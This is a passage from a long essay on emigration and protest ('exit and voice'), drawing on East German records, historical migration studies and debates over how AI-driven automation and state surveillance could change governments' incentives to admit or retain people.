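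In their game, Clark and colleagues count almost any withdrawal of support as exit, including voting for another party, working less or moving one's savings. People who cannot leave a democratic pole can therefore still exit by abandoning the governing party, and a rich person who cannot send money abroad can still decline to invest it. In a one-party state, emigration would be a much larger share of the exit available. A government in the game may also be wrong to give way. It may have taken away an unfair privilege, in which case the game describes Hirschman's capital flight, where the rich use a credible threat of exit to block a reform.

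### Better treatment with less protest

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) separates the decision to organise from the bargaining that follows, which helps to reconcile Hirschman's two claims about exit.

Suppose that citizens and their rulers have 100 to divide. If the citizens leave, each side gets 20 and the remaining 60 is lost. Unorganised citizens have to accept the rulers' offer of 20, which is just enough to keep them from leaving. Organised citizens can bargain. Gehlbach assumes that the two sides then evenly split the 60 they save by staying together, so the citizens get 20 plus 30, or 50. If organising uses up 20 of that, they keep 30, which is still more than the 20 they would get without organising.

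If leaving becomes more attractive, so that citizens would get 60 by going, the rulers have to offer them 60 even if they are unorganised. Organised citizens would get 70, which is 60 plus half of the only 20 now at stake, but organising costs 20 and would leave them with 50, so they don't organise. There is less protest than before, and the government treats them better. In general, organising is worthwhile only when it costs less than half of what both sides together would lose if the citizens left.

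The chance to leave therefore strengthens protest once people have organised, but gives them less reason to organise. The amount of protest is a poor measure of citizens' influence, and in this model a better chance of leaving never makes them worse off.

According to Gehlbach, rulers whose interests conflict with their citizens' always gain by making it harder to organise, but they don't always gain by making it harder to leave. People who cannot leave will accept worse terms, but they are also more likely to organise. A dictator may therefore have good reason to open the border while cracking down on protest.

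### People with no way out

Both models leave out the hardest part of protest, which is getting people to act together. A successful protest is a public good, like street lighting, so each person is tempted to let others take the risks, which economists call the free-rider problem. Clark and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside and study cases where it does not arise or people have already overcome it. Gehlbach accounts for the difficulty of organising but assumes that people will coordinate whenever it would leave them better off.

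The difficulty of leaving may help people to organise. Suppose a dictator multiplies the price of water by five. Nobody can stop drinking, and those who cannot move somewhere cheaper cannot solve the problem on their own, so many people become desperate at the same time. Each has more reason to expect that others will join a protest, and protest is safer in a large crowd. People who have lived in one place for a long time also know and trust their neighbours, which makes it easier to gather a crowd. These ties weaken if the most capable people keep leaving.

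A government might listen to people who cannot leave because they may be able to strike, rebel or vote it out. Clark and colleagues would count much of this as exit, so the disagreement is partly about words. But protest can also work by informing a government. Rulers often don't know how much their people can bear, and a ruler who hopes to collect taxes next year does not want to ruin the taxpayers this year. The first small protests may make him back down long before anyone could overthrow him. The game cannot include this effect because its government already knows everything relevant.

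If the chance to leave weakens protest, the worst situation may be one in which leaving is possible but not easy. Gehlbach cites work on Japan in which Leonard Schoppa argued that organisations reform when very few people leave, because protest is then strong, or when very many do, but not in between. Suppose, for example, that 70 of a town's 100 residents are angry, and that the government will back down if 60 people protest or 60 leave. If 30 of the angry residents leave and the other 40 protest, neither group is large enough to make the government back down.

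- If nobody can leave, all 70 protest and the government backs down.
- If leaving is possible but expensive, 20 of the angry residents go and the other 50 protest. Neither group is large enough, and nothing changes.
- If leaving is cheap, all 70 go and the government backs down.

In the middle case, the protest fails because the government counts only the 50 people protesting. It would back down if it also counted the 20 who had left. It might also back down if it feared that the 50 would soon follow, as Clark and colleagues would expect when the threat to leave is credible and the government needs the people making it. People who cannot leave may not protest either, because a government can make organising too dangerous.

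If there were two AI powers, some people would find it much easier to leave than others. A well-known scientist might have an offer from the other power, while most people would have no realistic prospect of admission. That lack of a way out should, on this argument, favour protest. But if the few who could leave were also the people most able to organise the rest, their departure could be enough to prevent it. A government that understood this would let them go and stop everyone else from leaving.

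## What has emigration done to the governments people left?

East Germany probably kept more detailed records on the people who wanted to leave than any other dictatorship, and it tried several ways of dealing with them over forty years. When the communist state was founded in 1949, it let people go. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) reports that the government hoped to be rid of "fascist remnants". About 2.7 million people, 15 per cent of the original population, left for West Germany over the next dozen years. The young and well educated were especially likely to go.

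East Germany outlawed emigration in 1952 and fenced its border with West Germany, but anyone who could get to East Berlin could still cross into West Berlin. Planners warned that emigration was endangering the country's industry, and in August 1961 the government responded by building the Berlin Wall to keep people in.

Ireland was losing people at a similar rate to East Germany but responded with a national plan to develop its economy. East Germany had lost an average of about 12 people per thousand a year, and Hirschman puts Ireland's rate between 1956 and 1961 at 15 per thousand, the highest in a century. The Irish had long called emigration a safety valve because it eased pressure on the government by letting the discontented leave. By the late 1950s they were comparing their country to a haemophiliac bleeding to death. Emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election, and the plan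 passed unopposed in 1958.

The plan attracted foreign capital and industry, and emigration fell considerably in the 1960s. Hirschman was not sure how much the plan contributed to the fall, because the British economy, which had employed most of the emigrants, was in trouble by then and needed fewer of them. But emigration had clearly changed Irish policy. Irish politicians had to face the voters, including emigrants' families. They also had an easier problem, since a government can try to provide jobs without giving up power.

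### Letting the critics go

After 1961 an East German who wanted to leave legally needed an exit visa, a permit that the state could refuse. About 25,000 people a year left with permission between 1962 and 1988. At first they were mostly pensioners and people who were sick or disabled, whom the state was glad not to support. In 1976 the interior minister privately recommended also releasing people with "a hostile, negative attitude" if they persisted in asking to leave. (West Germany paid ransoms for some emigrants, especially political prisoners, but only in about 5 per cent of cases.)

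Letting opponents leave gave anyone who wanted to emigrate a reason to become an opponent. Michel and colleagues argue that East Germany dealt with this by punishing people for applying to leave. Applicants could lose their jobs or go to prison, and many gave up. Those who carried on had shown that they were determined enough to cause trouble if they stayed.

To test this, Michel and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 files from an East Berlin archive, of which 540 were emigration applications open at some time between 1980 and 1989. They counted an applicant as an active opponent if the file recorded an act such as joining a protest, belonging to an opposition group or contacting a Western politician. About 19 per cent of first-time applicants met this definition.

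The state approved 29 per cent of first applications. Active opposition raised the chance of approval by about 12 percentage points, and the most threatening kinds raised it by 20. The effect was almost three times as large for people on their fourth or later application. Active opposition also made people about 15 points more likely to be put under surveillance or imprisoned in response to their application. The chance of approval was roughly 60 per cent for pensioners and 25 per cent for everyone else. Professionals were less than half as likely to be approved as the unemployed.

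All the files come from one city, and a statistical link cannot prove what officials were thinking. But Michel and colleagues worked from much the same papers the officials had, and the government's secret orders describe the same strategy. For most of its history, then, East Germany faced little pressure from legal emigration, because the government chose who could leave and mostly chose people it was glad to lose.

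### Why the safety valve stopped working

East Germany relaxed its emigration rules in 1983 largely because of pressure from other governments. Western countries had cut off credit to the Soviet bloc after Poland's rulers suppressed the trade union Solidarity, and East Germany was close to bankruptcy. West Germany agreed to two loans of a billion marks each, on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union wanted an arms agreement with the West and pressed East Germany to accept an international commitment to decide requests for family reunification within six months.

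In September 1983, an East German decree allowed anyone with family abroad to apply for an exit visa. People interpreted "family" loosely, and some cited very distant relatives. First-time applications rose from an average of 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Emigration rose from an average of 32,800 a year to 74,000 in 1984 and 56,900 in 1985, which meant 65,200 more people left over the two years than at the earlier rate. Officials hoped to get rid of "enemies, criminal elements, and other incorrigibles" and so end the demand for emigration permanently.

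East Germany's crime records, which included attempts to flee, show that using emigration as a safety valve went badly. A difference-in-differences comparison measures how much more crime changed afterwards in counties with above-median emigration in 1984 than in other counties. In 1985 the policy seemed to be working. Relative to pre-reform levels, ordinary crime fell by about 6 per cent in the high-emigration counties, border-related crime by 15 per cent and other political crime by 13 per cent.

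By 1987, border-related crime (attempts to cross illegally) was rising steeply. Over the whole period after the reform, it rose by more than 200 per cent in the high-emigration counties compared with the others. Petitions to the government about exit visas rose by about half. Ordinary crime stayed about 9 per cent lower, but the per-resident figures show no such fall, so it may just mean that fewer people lived there.

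The government had chosen who could leave, so the high-emigration counties were not a random selection. Before the reform, though, border-related crime had followed similar trends in both groups of counties. Stricter policing is also an unlikely explanation, because successful illegal crossings rose from 3,450 a year before the reform to 5,550 after it, according to West German figures.

Emigrants gave the people they left behind a contact in the West and a reason to follow. They also showed that defying the government could earn an exit visa. An internal report estimated that each approved departure usually produced one or two new applicants, and at that rate the government could not shorten the queue by letting people go.

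### How leaving and protest combined in 1989

In 1989 East Germany lost control over who left. Hungary's reforming communists had removed their border controls, and large numbers of East Germans escaped to the West through Hungary. Meanwhile, crowds began to demonstrate in Leipzig and other cities. Some chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here".

Hirschman had thought of leaving and protesting mainly as alternatives, but Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, pointed out that the fall of the East German regime did not fit this view. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, accepted that leaving and protesting had combined to bring the regime down. The government had spent years getting rid of its critics, and activists in Leipzig told him that "We're staying here" could mean "we're staying although we don't like it", but also "you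 won't get rid of us".

The two groups of protesters were uneasy allies. In September they marched separately in Leipzig, and one moderate reform group publicly begged people not to leave. The party leader, Erich Honecker, said he would not shed a tear for those who wanted to go.

Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point that let many people act at the same time without a leader. He suggests that protest needs such a trigger from outside the political system where a government is highly centralised and watches its people closely. Yet Michel and colleagues cite his work, among other research, as evidence that places with more emigration during the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989.

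These findings are compatible. News of an exodus can encourage people all over a country, including in towns that nobody has left. But a town that has been losing its most determined critics for years has fewer people left to organise a march. After the departures of 1984, some dissident groups had such high turnover that their members hardly knew one another. Emigration seems to have helped protest when it was sudden and visible to everyone, and weakened it when it was gradual and took people from the same local groups.

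On 9 November the party leaders announced freer travel, but they still intended people to apply for passports first. Crowds went to the Wall that night, mistakenly believing it was already open. A commander at one crossing received orders to pick out the "more aggressive" people and let them through with a stamp that would stop them from returning. The government was still trying to get rid of its opponents, but the crowds were far too large for that to work.

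East Germany ceased to exist soon after the exit and protest, so they did not make it a better-governed state. Communists in Poland and Hungary could allow free elections and still have a country afterwards, but a democratic East Germany had much less reason to exist next to a bigger and richer German democracy. In the free elections of March 1990, the parties that promised the fastest unification won.

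### Effects on the politics of those who stayed

Emigration can also change a country's politics long after the emigrants leave. Revolutions in the German states led to democratic elections in 1848, but by 1851 the old rulers had restored their power. About 600,000 Germans moved to the United States between 1849 and 1854, some for political reasons and many for economic ones. *Exit and Voice* (Barsbai and Rapoport, 2026), a set of slides on unfinished research, examines what happened in the places that lost the most people.

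Barsbai and Rapoport used passenger lists to estimate emigration from each place and compared it with the Nazi vote in the 1928 election. They controlled for the politics of each place's representatives in 1848, its newspapers and, for Prussian counties, social and economic conditions. Across 242 Prussian counties, a rise of one standard deviation in emigration (about half a per cent of the population) was associated with a Nazi vote 0.41 percentage points higher, an increase of about a quarter on the average vote of 1.6 per cent. Across 3,303 German towns, the equivalent increase was 11 per cent.

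Emigration just before or after the revolutionary years shows no clear link with the Nazi vote once the comparison accounts for the other factors. This suggests that the effect came from losing people with liberal convictions rather than from population loss alone. Towns with more emigration in the revolutionary years also lost more of the newspapers they had in 1848 and had a higher share of extremist papers in 1927. *Selective emigration after Germany's failed 1848 revolutions*, a summary of the same research, attributes 10 to 20 per cent of the Nazis' 1928 votes to this emigration.

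That estimate is uncertain because the lists give a last place of residence for only about 15 per cent of passengers, and much else happened in Germany over the following eighty years. To deal with other possible causes, Barsbai and Rapoport also isolated the emigration caused by bad weather in the 1840s in places where people already had relatives and former neighbours in America. The estimated effect was about as large but much less certain. The same towns also voted more for the conservative nationalists of the 1920s, so the effect, if real, was probably a general shift to the right.

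Some of the exiles' politics gained support in America. *Leadership and Social Movements* (Dippel and Heblich, 2018) studies the role of exiled leaders of 1848 in the movement against slavery. Barsbai and Rapoport cite its estimate that one such exile in a town raised enlistment in the Union Army by 80 per cent. If both sets of findings are right, emigration preserved liberal values in America while weakening them in the country the exiles left.

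In Moldova emigration had the opposite effect. After Russia's financial crisis of 1998, many Moldovans left to find work, some in Western Europe and others in Russia. *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues, 2017) found that this changed how people at home voted over the next decade and helped to bring down the last Communist government in Europe. The paper compared the effects of emigration to more and less democratic countries, and its results suggest that emigrants passed information and political ideas back home.

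The Germans who emigrated overseas after 1848 included many committed democrats who had just been defeated at home. Most Moldovans left for work, so their departure did not remove the government's critics in the same way. Moldova also held elections, so people at home could act on what they heard from abroad.

Swedish emigration to America had effects closer to those Turgot had hoped for. Karadja and Prawitz (2016) used severe local frosts, combined with the cost of travel within Sweden, to separate the effects of emigration from those of other local conditions. The 2019 version of their paper, *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, reports that in places that lost more people, more of those who stayed joined the labour movement, went on strike and voted, and welfare spending rose. But in Italy before the First World War, the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher, according to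 a study Hirschman cites. The Swedish research makes a stronger case that emigration was the cause, but one country's experience does not settle the matter for others.

### Who is able to leave?

Hirschman thought people's ability to "vote with their feet" was unequal because their incomes and wealth were unequal. Language also affects how easily people can leave. Irish emigrants in England and East Germans in West Germany could look for work as soon as they arrived, in a language they already spoke.

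Having family abroad can matter even more. Under the decree of 1983, East Germans with a relative abroad had the legal grounds to apply to leave, and 59 per cent of first-time applicants in the East Berlin files cited family reasons. When Cuba allowed a mass departure by sea from the port of Mariel in 1980, ordinary Cubans could apply only if a relative came from the United States to collect them.

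Skills help people find work abroad but may make it harder for them to leave. East German officials refused to let doctors and nurses go on the grounds that their patients would suffer, which was true but also convenient for the government. When skilled people leave freely, those who stay may have fewer doctors and teachers, and are often the people who can least afford to go elsewhere for help.

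The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised a deeper objection in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002), which concerns cultural and religious groups within liberal states. Some liberals would let such groups run their own affairs as long as members are free to leave. Okin replied that a girl in a group that subordinates women may get little education, marry young and grow up unable to imagine another life. The members who most need the right to leave are therefore the least able to use it, and because they can't credibly threaten to leave, they also have less influence inside the group.

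Chandran Kukathas, another political philosopher, defends the view Okin attacked, most fully in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He considers people free to leave if nobody forces them to stay, even when they would lose a great deal by leaving. He accepts that some groups treat their members badly, but argues that a state trying to make leaving easy for everyone would have to supervise how every group raises and educates its children. He trusts the state with that power even less than he trusts the groups.

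Okin is more convincing about who gets protection. Kukathas has a good point about the remedy, which would matter more if a few AI powers already had great control over daily life. But his view relies on a wider society that will take in people who leave their group, and someone leaving an AI power may have no such society to go to.

### What it took to put a government under pressure

West Germany was an almost ideal destination for East Germans. It was larger and richer than East Germany, and it automatically gave them entry and citizenship. All this was already true in the 1950s, when mass emigration led East Germany to build the Wall. West Germany's policies and wealth made it possible for people to leave in huge numbers, but could not stop their government from closing the border.

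In 1989 the East German government could no longer close every way out, because Hungary had opened its border and Soviet control over the region had weakened. People were leaving too quickly for the government to let out only those it wanted to lose, and a great many of those who stayed were protesting. These conditions were not necessary in Ireland, where the government could not easily keep people in and voters could make emigration a political issue.

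West Germany took in East Germans because it regarded them as its own citizens. The United States and China don't regard each other's people that way, so people leaving an AI power are unlikely to have a similar refuge. A rival could still bargain for their release, as West Germany did with its loans to East Germany. In 1974 the United States also made trade with communist countries depend on whether they let people emigrate. But such bargaining works only on a government that badly needs something from abroad, and a country that controls its own AI, chips and data centres may need less than East Germany did.

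## Who would admit migrants once AI does much of the work?

West Germany took in East Germans as fellow citizens, whatever work they could do. Most foreigners can settle in a rich country only if its government has a reason to admit them. Employers may want their labour, or the government may want their taxes, especially if the population is ageing. They may have a spouse or parent in the country, or a claim to asylum. Occasionally a government admits people because their arrival embarrasses a rival.

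Automation directly weakens the first two reasons. It also weakens the argument that ageing countries need migrants, because machines could fill labour shortages and a tax on their owners could fund pensions. Family ties and the duty not to send refugees back to persecution don't depend on migrants' economic usefulness, although a government that has no use for refugees may try harder to stop them from reaching its border. Rivalry could become a stronger reason than it is now.

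These reasons are connected because many family migrants follow a relative who came to work. If a country stops admitting workers, it will eventually have fewer foreign residents whose relatives can join them.

### Employers as allies of migrants

Many countries let employers start the process of admitting a foreign worker. *The influence of skill-based policies on the immigrant selection process* calls these systems demand-driven. The government usually caps admissions and lists the eligible occupations, but it admits a foreigner only once an employer has offered a job. Often the employer must also show that no local worker is available. The United States pioneered this approach. The European Union's Blue Card, a permit for skilled workers created in 2009, also requires a contract or a binding job offer.

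Where a work visa requires a job offer, immigration for work could nearly stop without any change in the law. If firms can rent an AI system that does the job, they make no offers, and the foreigners who would have filled those jobs cannot apply for visas.

Employers also influence the law itself. *Open Trade, Closed Borders* (Peters 2014) argues that rich countries tend to restrict low-skilled immigration when they open up to trade. Suppose a country keeps out foreign clothing with a high tariff. Its own clothing factories need cheap labour, so their owners press the government to admit migrants. If the tariff is removed, imports drive some factories out of business and others move abroad, where labour is cheaper. The owners no longer need migrants at home and, according to *Trade, Foreign Direct Investment, and Immigration Policy Making in the United States*, spend their political capital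 on other issues. Politicians can then restrict immigration, as its opponents want, without offending business.

In her later book, *Trading Barriers*, Peters adds that rising productivity has let the firms that stayed do more with fewer workers. This part of the argument applies most directly to AI.

Peters tested the theory with data on low-skilled immigration policy in nineteen countries and territories between 1783 and 2010, including Argentina, Japan, Kuwait and the United States. According to *Free Trade, Closed Doors* (2017), a review of the book in Finance & Development, the link between freer trade and tighter immigration policy holds over long periods and in very different places. But it is hard to be sure of the cause over two centuries, because many of these countries also gave workers the vote and built welfare states, and either change could have led governments to restrict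 immigration more.

Liao (2023), in *The Effect of Firm Lobbying on High-Skilled Visa Adjudication*, provides more direct evidence that firms can influence admissions. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the American government began to refuse more applications for the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. Liao found that lobbying the officials in charge cut firms' refusal rates by at least 4.5 percentage points. Facchini and his co-authors found that lobbying on migration is smaller than on trade and concentrated in fewer industries and organisations. Migrants could therefore lose much of their business support if a few industries automated.

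American policy in 2025 was a good test of Peters's theory. In *Trump, Trade, and Immigration*, she had argued that a government would find it difficult to restrict both trade and immigration, because tariffs bring low-skilled production home and employers then demand workers. The second Trump administration restricted both, though employers had some influence. In June 2025 officials told immigration agents to largely stop raiding farms, hotels and restaurants, but they reversed the order within days. In October the Labor Department lowered the minimum pay that farms must offer foreign seasonal workers. The pressure Peters predicted was real, but it did not reopen the border, and it would probably be weaker still if the factories that tariffs brought home used robots.

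### What farmers did when their workers could not come

From 1942 to 1964, the bracero programme brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work. The American government ended it partly to raise the wages of American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, examined the effects of excluding almost half a million braceros. If farms had kept growing the same crops by the same methods, wages should have risen most in the states that had relied most on braceros. They found no measurable effect on wages or employment. Farmers had adopted methods that needed less labour and had changed what they grew.

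The Center for Immigration Studies (2024), an American group that favours lower immigration, describes 1965 as a year of transition to higher farm wages. Clemens and colleagues compared states that had used many braceros with states that had used few or none, so both accounts could be right if wages were rising in most of the country.

The best-known change was in tomatoes for canning, which machines soon harvested. Whether farmers mechanised depended heavily on how easily they could get workers. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* says that, until fairly recently, American farms could get as many immigrant workers as they needed and so had little reason to invest in labour-saving machines. In 1979 opponents of such machines sued the University of California for using public money to develop the tomato harvester.

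In the bracero case, restricting immigration led to mechanisation. Peters's theory also requires mechanisation to make restriction easier. San, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, found that ending the programme encouraged new farm technology but still left farm owners worse off, judging by farm values. Most growers would presumably have preferred to keep the braceros. Employers therefore stop wanting migrants when a machine is cheaper or better, not as soon as one exists. A grower who has already paid for a machine has much less reason to lobby for workers, so restriction and automation can then reinforce each other.

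This takes time, and crops rot quickly. When Germany banned seasonal workers from entering during the pandemic in 2020, the authorities offered local people financial incentives and set up websites to match them with farms. Few took the work, according to *Seasonal workers wanted! Germany’s seasonal labour migration regime and the COVID-19 pandemic*. Within weeks the government let farms fly in workers from eastern Europe. AI running on an ordinary computer could replace an office worker much faster than an engineer could design a machine to pick asparagus.

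AI might therefore reverse rich countries' long-standing and general preference for admitting engineers and accountants over cleaners and fruit pickers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI, unlike the machines of the industrial revolution, automates mental rather than physical work. If so, demand for foreign accountants could disappear while hospitals and farms are still short of staff. Japan has long been among the heaviest users of industrial robots, yet in 2019 it created a new visa for jobs such as nursing care, construction and farming, and by October 2024 it had a record 2.3 million foreign workers. Better robots could end demand for foreign manual workers too, but probably later.

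### Admission after the jobs have gone

Some Western European governments stopped recruiting foreign workers in the 1970s, when they decided they no longer needed them. West Germany had recruited workers from Turkey, Yugoslavia and elsewhere during its long boom, calling them guest workers because it expected them to go home. It ended recruitment in November 1973, during the oil crisis, and France followed in July 1974.

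In 1973 West Germany had about 2.6 million foreign workers and 4 million foreign residents. By 1980 the number of workers had fallen to about 2 million, but the number of residents had risen to about 4.5 million. Workers from outside the European Community knew that if they left they might never get back in, so many stayed and sent for their families. The French government tried to restrict family members' entry, but in 1978 France's highest administrative court ruled that foreigners living there legally had a right to a normal family life.

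Family migration can continue for years after the demand for labour has gone, as long as courts protect it. But it helps only people with relatives in the country they want to move to. More than five million people of Chinese origin live in the United States, so many people in China have family there, though often not closely related enough to qualify for a visa. Far fewer Americans have family in China. If these two countries were the AI powers, family migration would mostly be from China to the United States.

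Asylum is a weaker substitute, because no state has to resettle refugees from abroad. For the fiscal year that began in October 2025, the United States cut its resettlement cap from 125,000 to 7,500 and reserved most of the places for white South Africans.

Governments adopted these restrictions on immigration for reasons that had little to do with AI, which had not caused mass unemployment in any country by the autumn of 2026. Public opinion can also change much faster than the demand for labour. Gallup's annual poll found that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in June 2025. If business support for immigration declined, migrants would be more exposed to such swings in either direction.

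### When a government can afford to lose people

If AI does much of the work, states may also care less about people leaving. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments have served their people, including by providing schools and granting political rights, partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems produce most of the wealth and guard the state, that reason disappears, even if nobody plans to take power from the public and every AI system does what its owner asks.

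Suppose a worker pays $15,000 a year in tax and uses $10,000 worth of public services. If she leaves, the government loses $5,000 a year. Now suppose she loses her job to AI, pays no tax, and receives a $20,000 annual benefit while still using $10,000 worth of services. The government would save $30,000 a year if she left. In the exit and voice game, this would make her threat to leave worthless. The government might even pay her to go, as West Germany did in 1983 when it offered some unemployed foreign workers 10,500 marks to return home for good.

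This should make it easier to leave, as it was for East German pensioners. But a receiving state with the same benefits and services would have to pay the $30,000 that the sending state saved, so the same change makes it reluctant to let her in.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument from the experience of oil states. Rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing their people's work, tend to be worse governed because their rulers can get rich without a productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have this effect on many more countries. They compare AI to the sudden arrival of a billion immigrants who are smarter, cheaper and faster than the people already there. Human immigrants would have to compete with these AI workers.

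They would see the curse taking hold if government revenue came to look more like that of an oil state. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil, by their figures, supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By this measure most rich countries are still far from resembling oil states.

Norway is the most obvious counterexample to the theory. It has built a fund worth over $1.7 trillion with its oil money, and its people are among the best off in the world. *When Capital Buys Intelligence*, a response to Drago and Laine, contrasts it with Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches ordinary people. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and that few countries are as well governed. They cite research showing that most states became less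 democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. If AI follows the same pattern, today's democracies have a decent chance of avoiding the curse, much better than a one-party state's.

Another kind of objection is that several Gulf monarchies share oil money generously with their citizens although they are not democracies. Research cited in *The Intelligence Curse* attributes this generosity to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones.

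Some critics accept the danger but think better institutions could prevent it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. These would give people influence that doesn't depend on their economic value, as voting already does. They would do little for foreigners who want to immigrate, because foreigners could not be selected.

There is also disagreement about how far AI will advance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while people are still better at many jobs, governments will still need taxpayers. Carvalho also expects elites to lose interest in the public if machines replace it, but presents this as an extreme outcome worth preparing for, not the most likely one.

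The Gulf monarchies admit large numbers of foreigners to work but very rarely make them citizens, so these workers get wages and almost no share of the oil money. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. An AI power that still needed some human labour could admit workers on the same terms, then send them home if it later replaced them with machines.

### Income that stays behind

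In Tiebout's model everyone lives on dividends. Widespread automation could create a similar situation in one sense, because many people would no longer have a job keeping them in one place. But living on capital they own would be very different from living on government benefits.

Two people each have an income of $30,000 a year. One gets it from $600,000 of shares that pay 5 per cent, while the other owns nothing and gets it from her government as a benefit paid to residents. Both are thinking of moving to a rival pole that pays newcomers no benefit for the first five years. Moving would cost each of them $20,000.

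The shareholder keeps his dividends, so his switching cost is $20,000. The benefit recipient would lose $30,000 a year for five years, which is worth about $130,000 today at an interest rate of 5 per cent. Adding the same $20,000 brings her switching cost to about $150,000. If the two poles are otherwise equally attractive to her, her government can take that much from her, whether in money, privacy or freedom of speech, before she has any reason to leave. If the rival never paid her a benefit, she would lose an income worth $600,000, the same as the value of the shareholder's shares.

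She might not be able to leave. With no savings, she would need a job in the new country for the first five years, and AI may be doing the jobs there too.

Some governments already pay this kind of benefit. Alaska shares part of its oil wealth with its residents every year, and paid each of them $1,000 in 2025. People who leave for good lose the payment. The United States government, by contrast, pays Social Security pensions to retired citizens living in most foreign countries. A government could therefore keep paying an AI benefit to citizens who move abroad, but it would have little reason to do so for those who move to a rival.

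Newcomers have more protection when they move within a federation. Alaska originally planned to pay residents more the longer they had lived there, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that it could not. No court could impose such a rule on two rival powers. Even in the European Union, where citizens of one member state can settle in any other, people who are neither working nor looking for work generally need health insurance and enough money to live on if they want to stay longer than three months. If automation left most Europeans without jobs, this requirement could apply to most of the people who now have a right to move.

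A benefit also gives the government power over people who don't intend to leave. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistributing AI wealth would protect people's incomes but make them dependent on the state, which used to depend on their taxes. A government could threaten to stop paying its critics. But carrying out the threat against someone it wanted to keep would be unwise, because a person who has lost the benefit has much less to lose by emigrating.

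Private capital is safer from this threat, but not completely safe. If the most valuable shares are in the pole's own AI companies, its government can freeze the dividends of anyone who moves to the rival pole. Most people also own few or no shares. Unless ownership spreads, portable income will mainly protect the rich, who already find it easiest to leave.

### Reasons to admit people anyway

AI could also make governments more generous by making them much richer. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $300,000 for each of its 5.6 million people. If Norway admitted 1,000 foreigners and gave each an equal claim on the fund, every existing share would shrink by about $54. Admitting a million would shrink each share by about $46,000. A rich AI pole could easily afford to admit 1,000 people on these terms, but its voters would probably resist admitting a million.

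Admitting a small number of migrants could still serve preservation, but it would not offer refuge to a whole population. AI would not create more land either, so newcomers would still compete with residents for housing. Drago and Laine think competition between states would discourage governments from paying even their own people a basic income, because a state that spent its AI revenue on benefits could fall behind one that spent it on more AI. If they are right, foreigners could expect even less support.

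Rivalry can also make a government want people it has no economic use for. After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, about 200,000 people fled, and Western countries quickly resettled most of them. The United States took more than 30,000. Western governments could point to the refugees as evidence against communism, though labor shortages in Western Europe and America also made it easier to admit them.

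The United States was similarly generous to Cubans. From 1966 a special law let most Cubans who reached the country apply for permanent residence after a short wait, which people fleeing other dictatorships could not do. But in the summer of 1994 more than 30,000 Cubans set out on rafts and small boats, and the American government began taking those it picked up at sea to its naval base at Guantánamo Bay instead of to the United States. It changed its policy because too many people were coming, even though the Cuban government was still communist and an enemy of the United States.

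## Can a state use AI to stop people from leaving?

People who have a country to go to still have to get out of their own. Stanford CDDRL's *Emigration Policy Under Authoritarianism and Incentives to Break the Law*, a summary of research on East Germany's 1983 reform, reports that 79 per cent of autocracies restrict emigration, compared with 4 per cent of democracies. The figures come from V-Dem, which has experts rate countries' political institutions. They count any restriction on citizens' foreign travel, so they group a government that refuses passports to a few dissidents with North Korea, where leaving without permission is a crime.

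AI might let a government stop the people it most wants to keep from leaving, while nearly everyone else travels as usual. A government can already close its border without AI. North Korea did so in 2020 because of the pandemic, adding fences and ordering guards to shoot. The number of its people who reached South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 63 in 2021. But a country that shuts everyone in also loses foreign study, business travel and much of its trade.

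### Passports and exit bans

Of the two likely AI poles, China has far more extensive exit controls. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) identifies three methods: the state restricts access to passports, bans some passport holders from leaving, and punishes people who leave without permission.

The easiest way to stop people from leaving is to withhold their passports. China made passports easier to get from 2002, but never extended the simpler procedure to Tibet, several other Tibetan and Hui areas, or Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Applicants there could wait years. In 2016 the authorities in Xinjiang confiscated every passport they had issued.

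Human Rights Watch (2025) found that dozens of places elsewhere in China had also become difficult to leave, because the police associated them with online fraud or illegal emigration. The rules could apply to anyone registered in one of these places, even people who had moved to another province years before. Applicants might need bank statements, an employment contract, proof of a clean criminal record and the approval of several police and Communist Party offices, and some gave up.

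Public employers also collect their employees' passports for "safekeeping". This used to affect mainly senior officials but now extends to staff at schools, universities and hospitals. Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens* quotes a retired civil servant in Anhui province who said his former workplace had collected passports around 2018 and still had his.

These controls require only a list of districts and a locked drawer for the passports. AI could make refusals more precise by assessing each applicant separately instead of treating a whole county as suspect. An ordinary person from a suspect county might then get a passport more easily, while a critic from Shanghai might lose one. The government could also reassess every passport holder daily at little cost, instead of only when they apply.

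A decree that took effect on 15 September 2026 widened China's grounds for exit bans. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), the authorities may now impose exit bans of up to three years on citizens who have broken the law abroad in ways that endanger national security "or interests". They may also stop people from leaving if they break export control rules in a way that threatens China's industrial or technological security, which matters to anyone who works on AI. The authorities must normally give written reasons, but can withhold notice if disclosure might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

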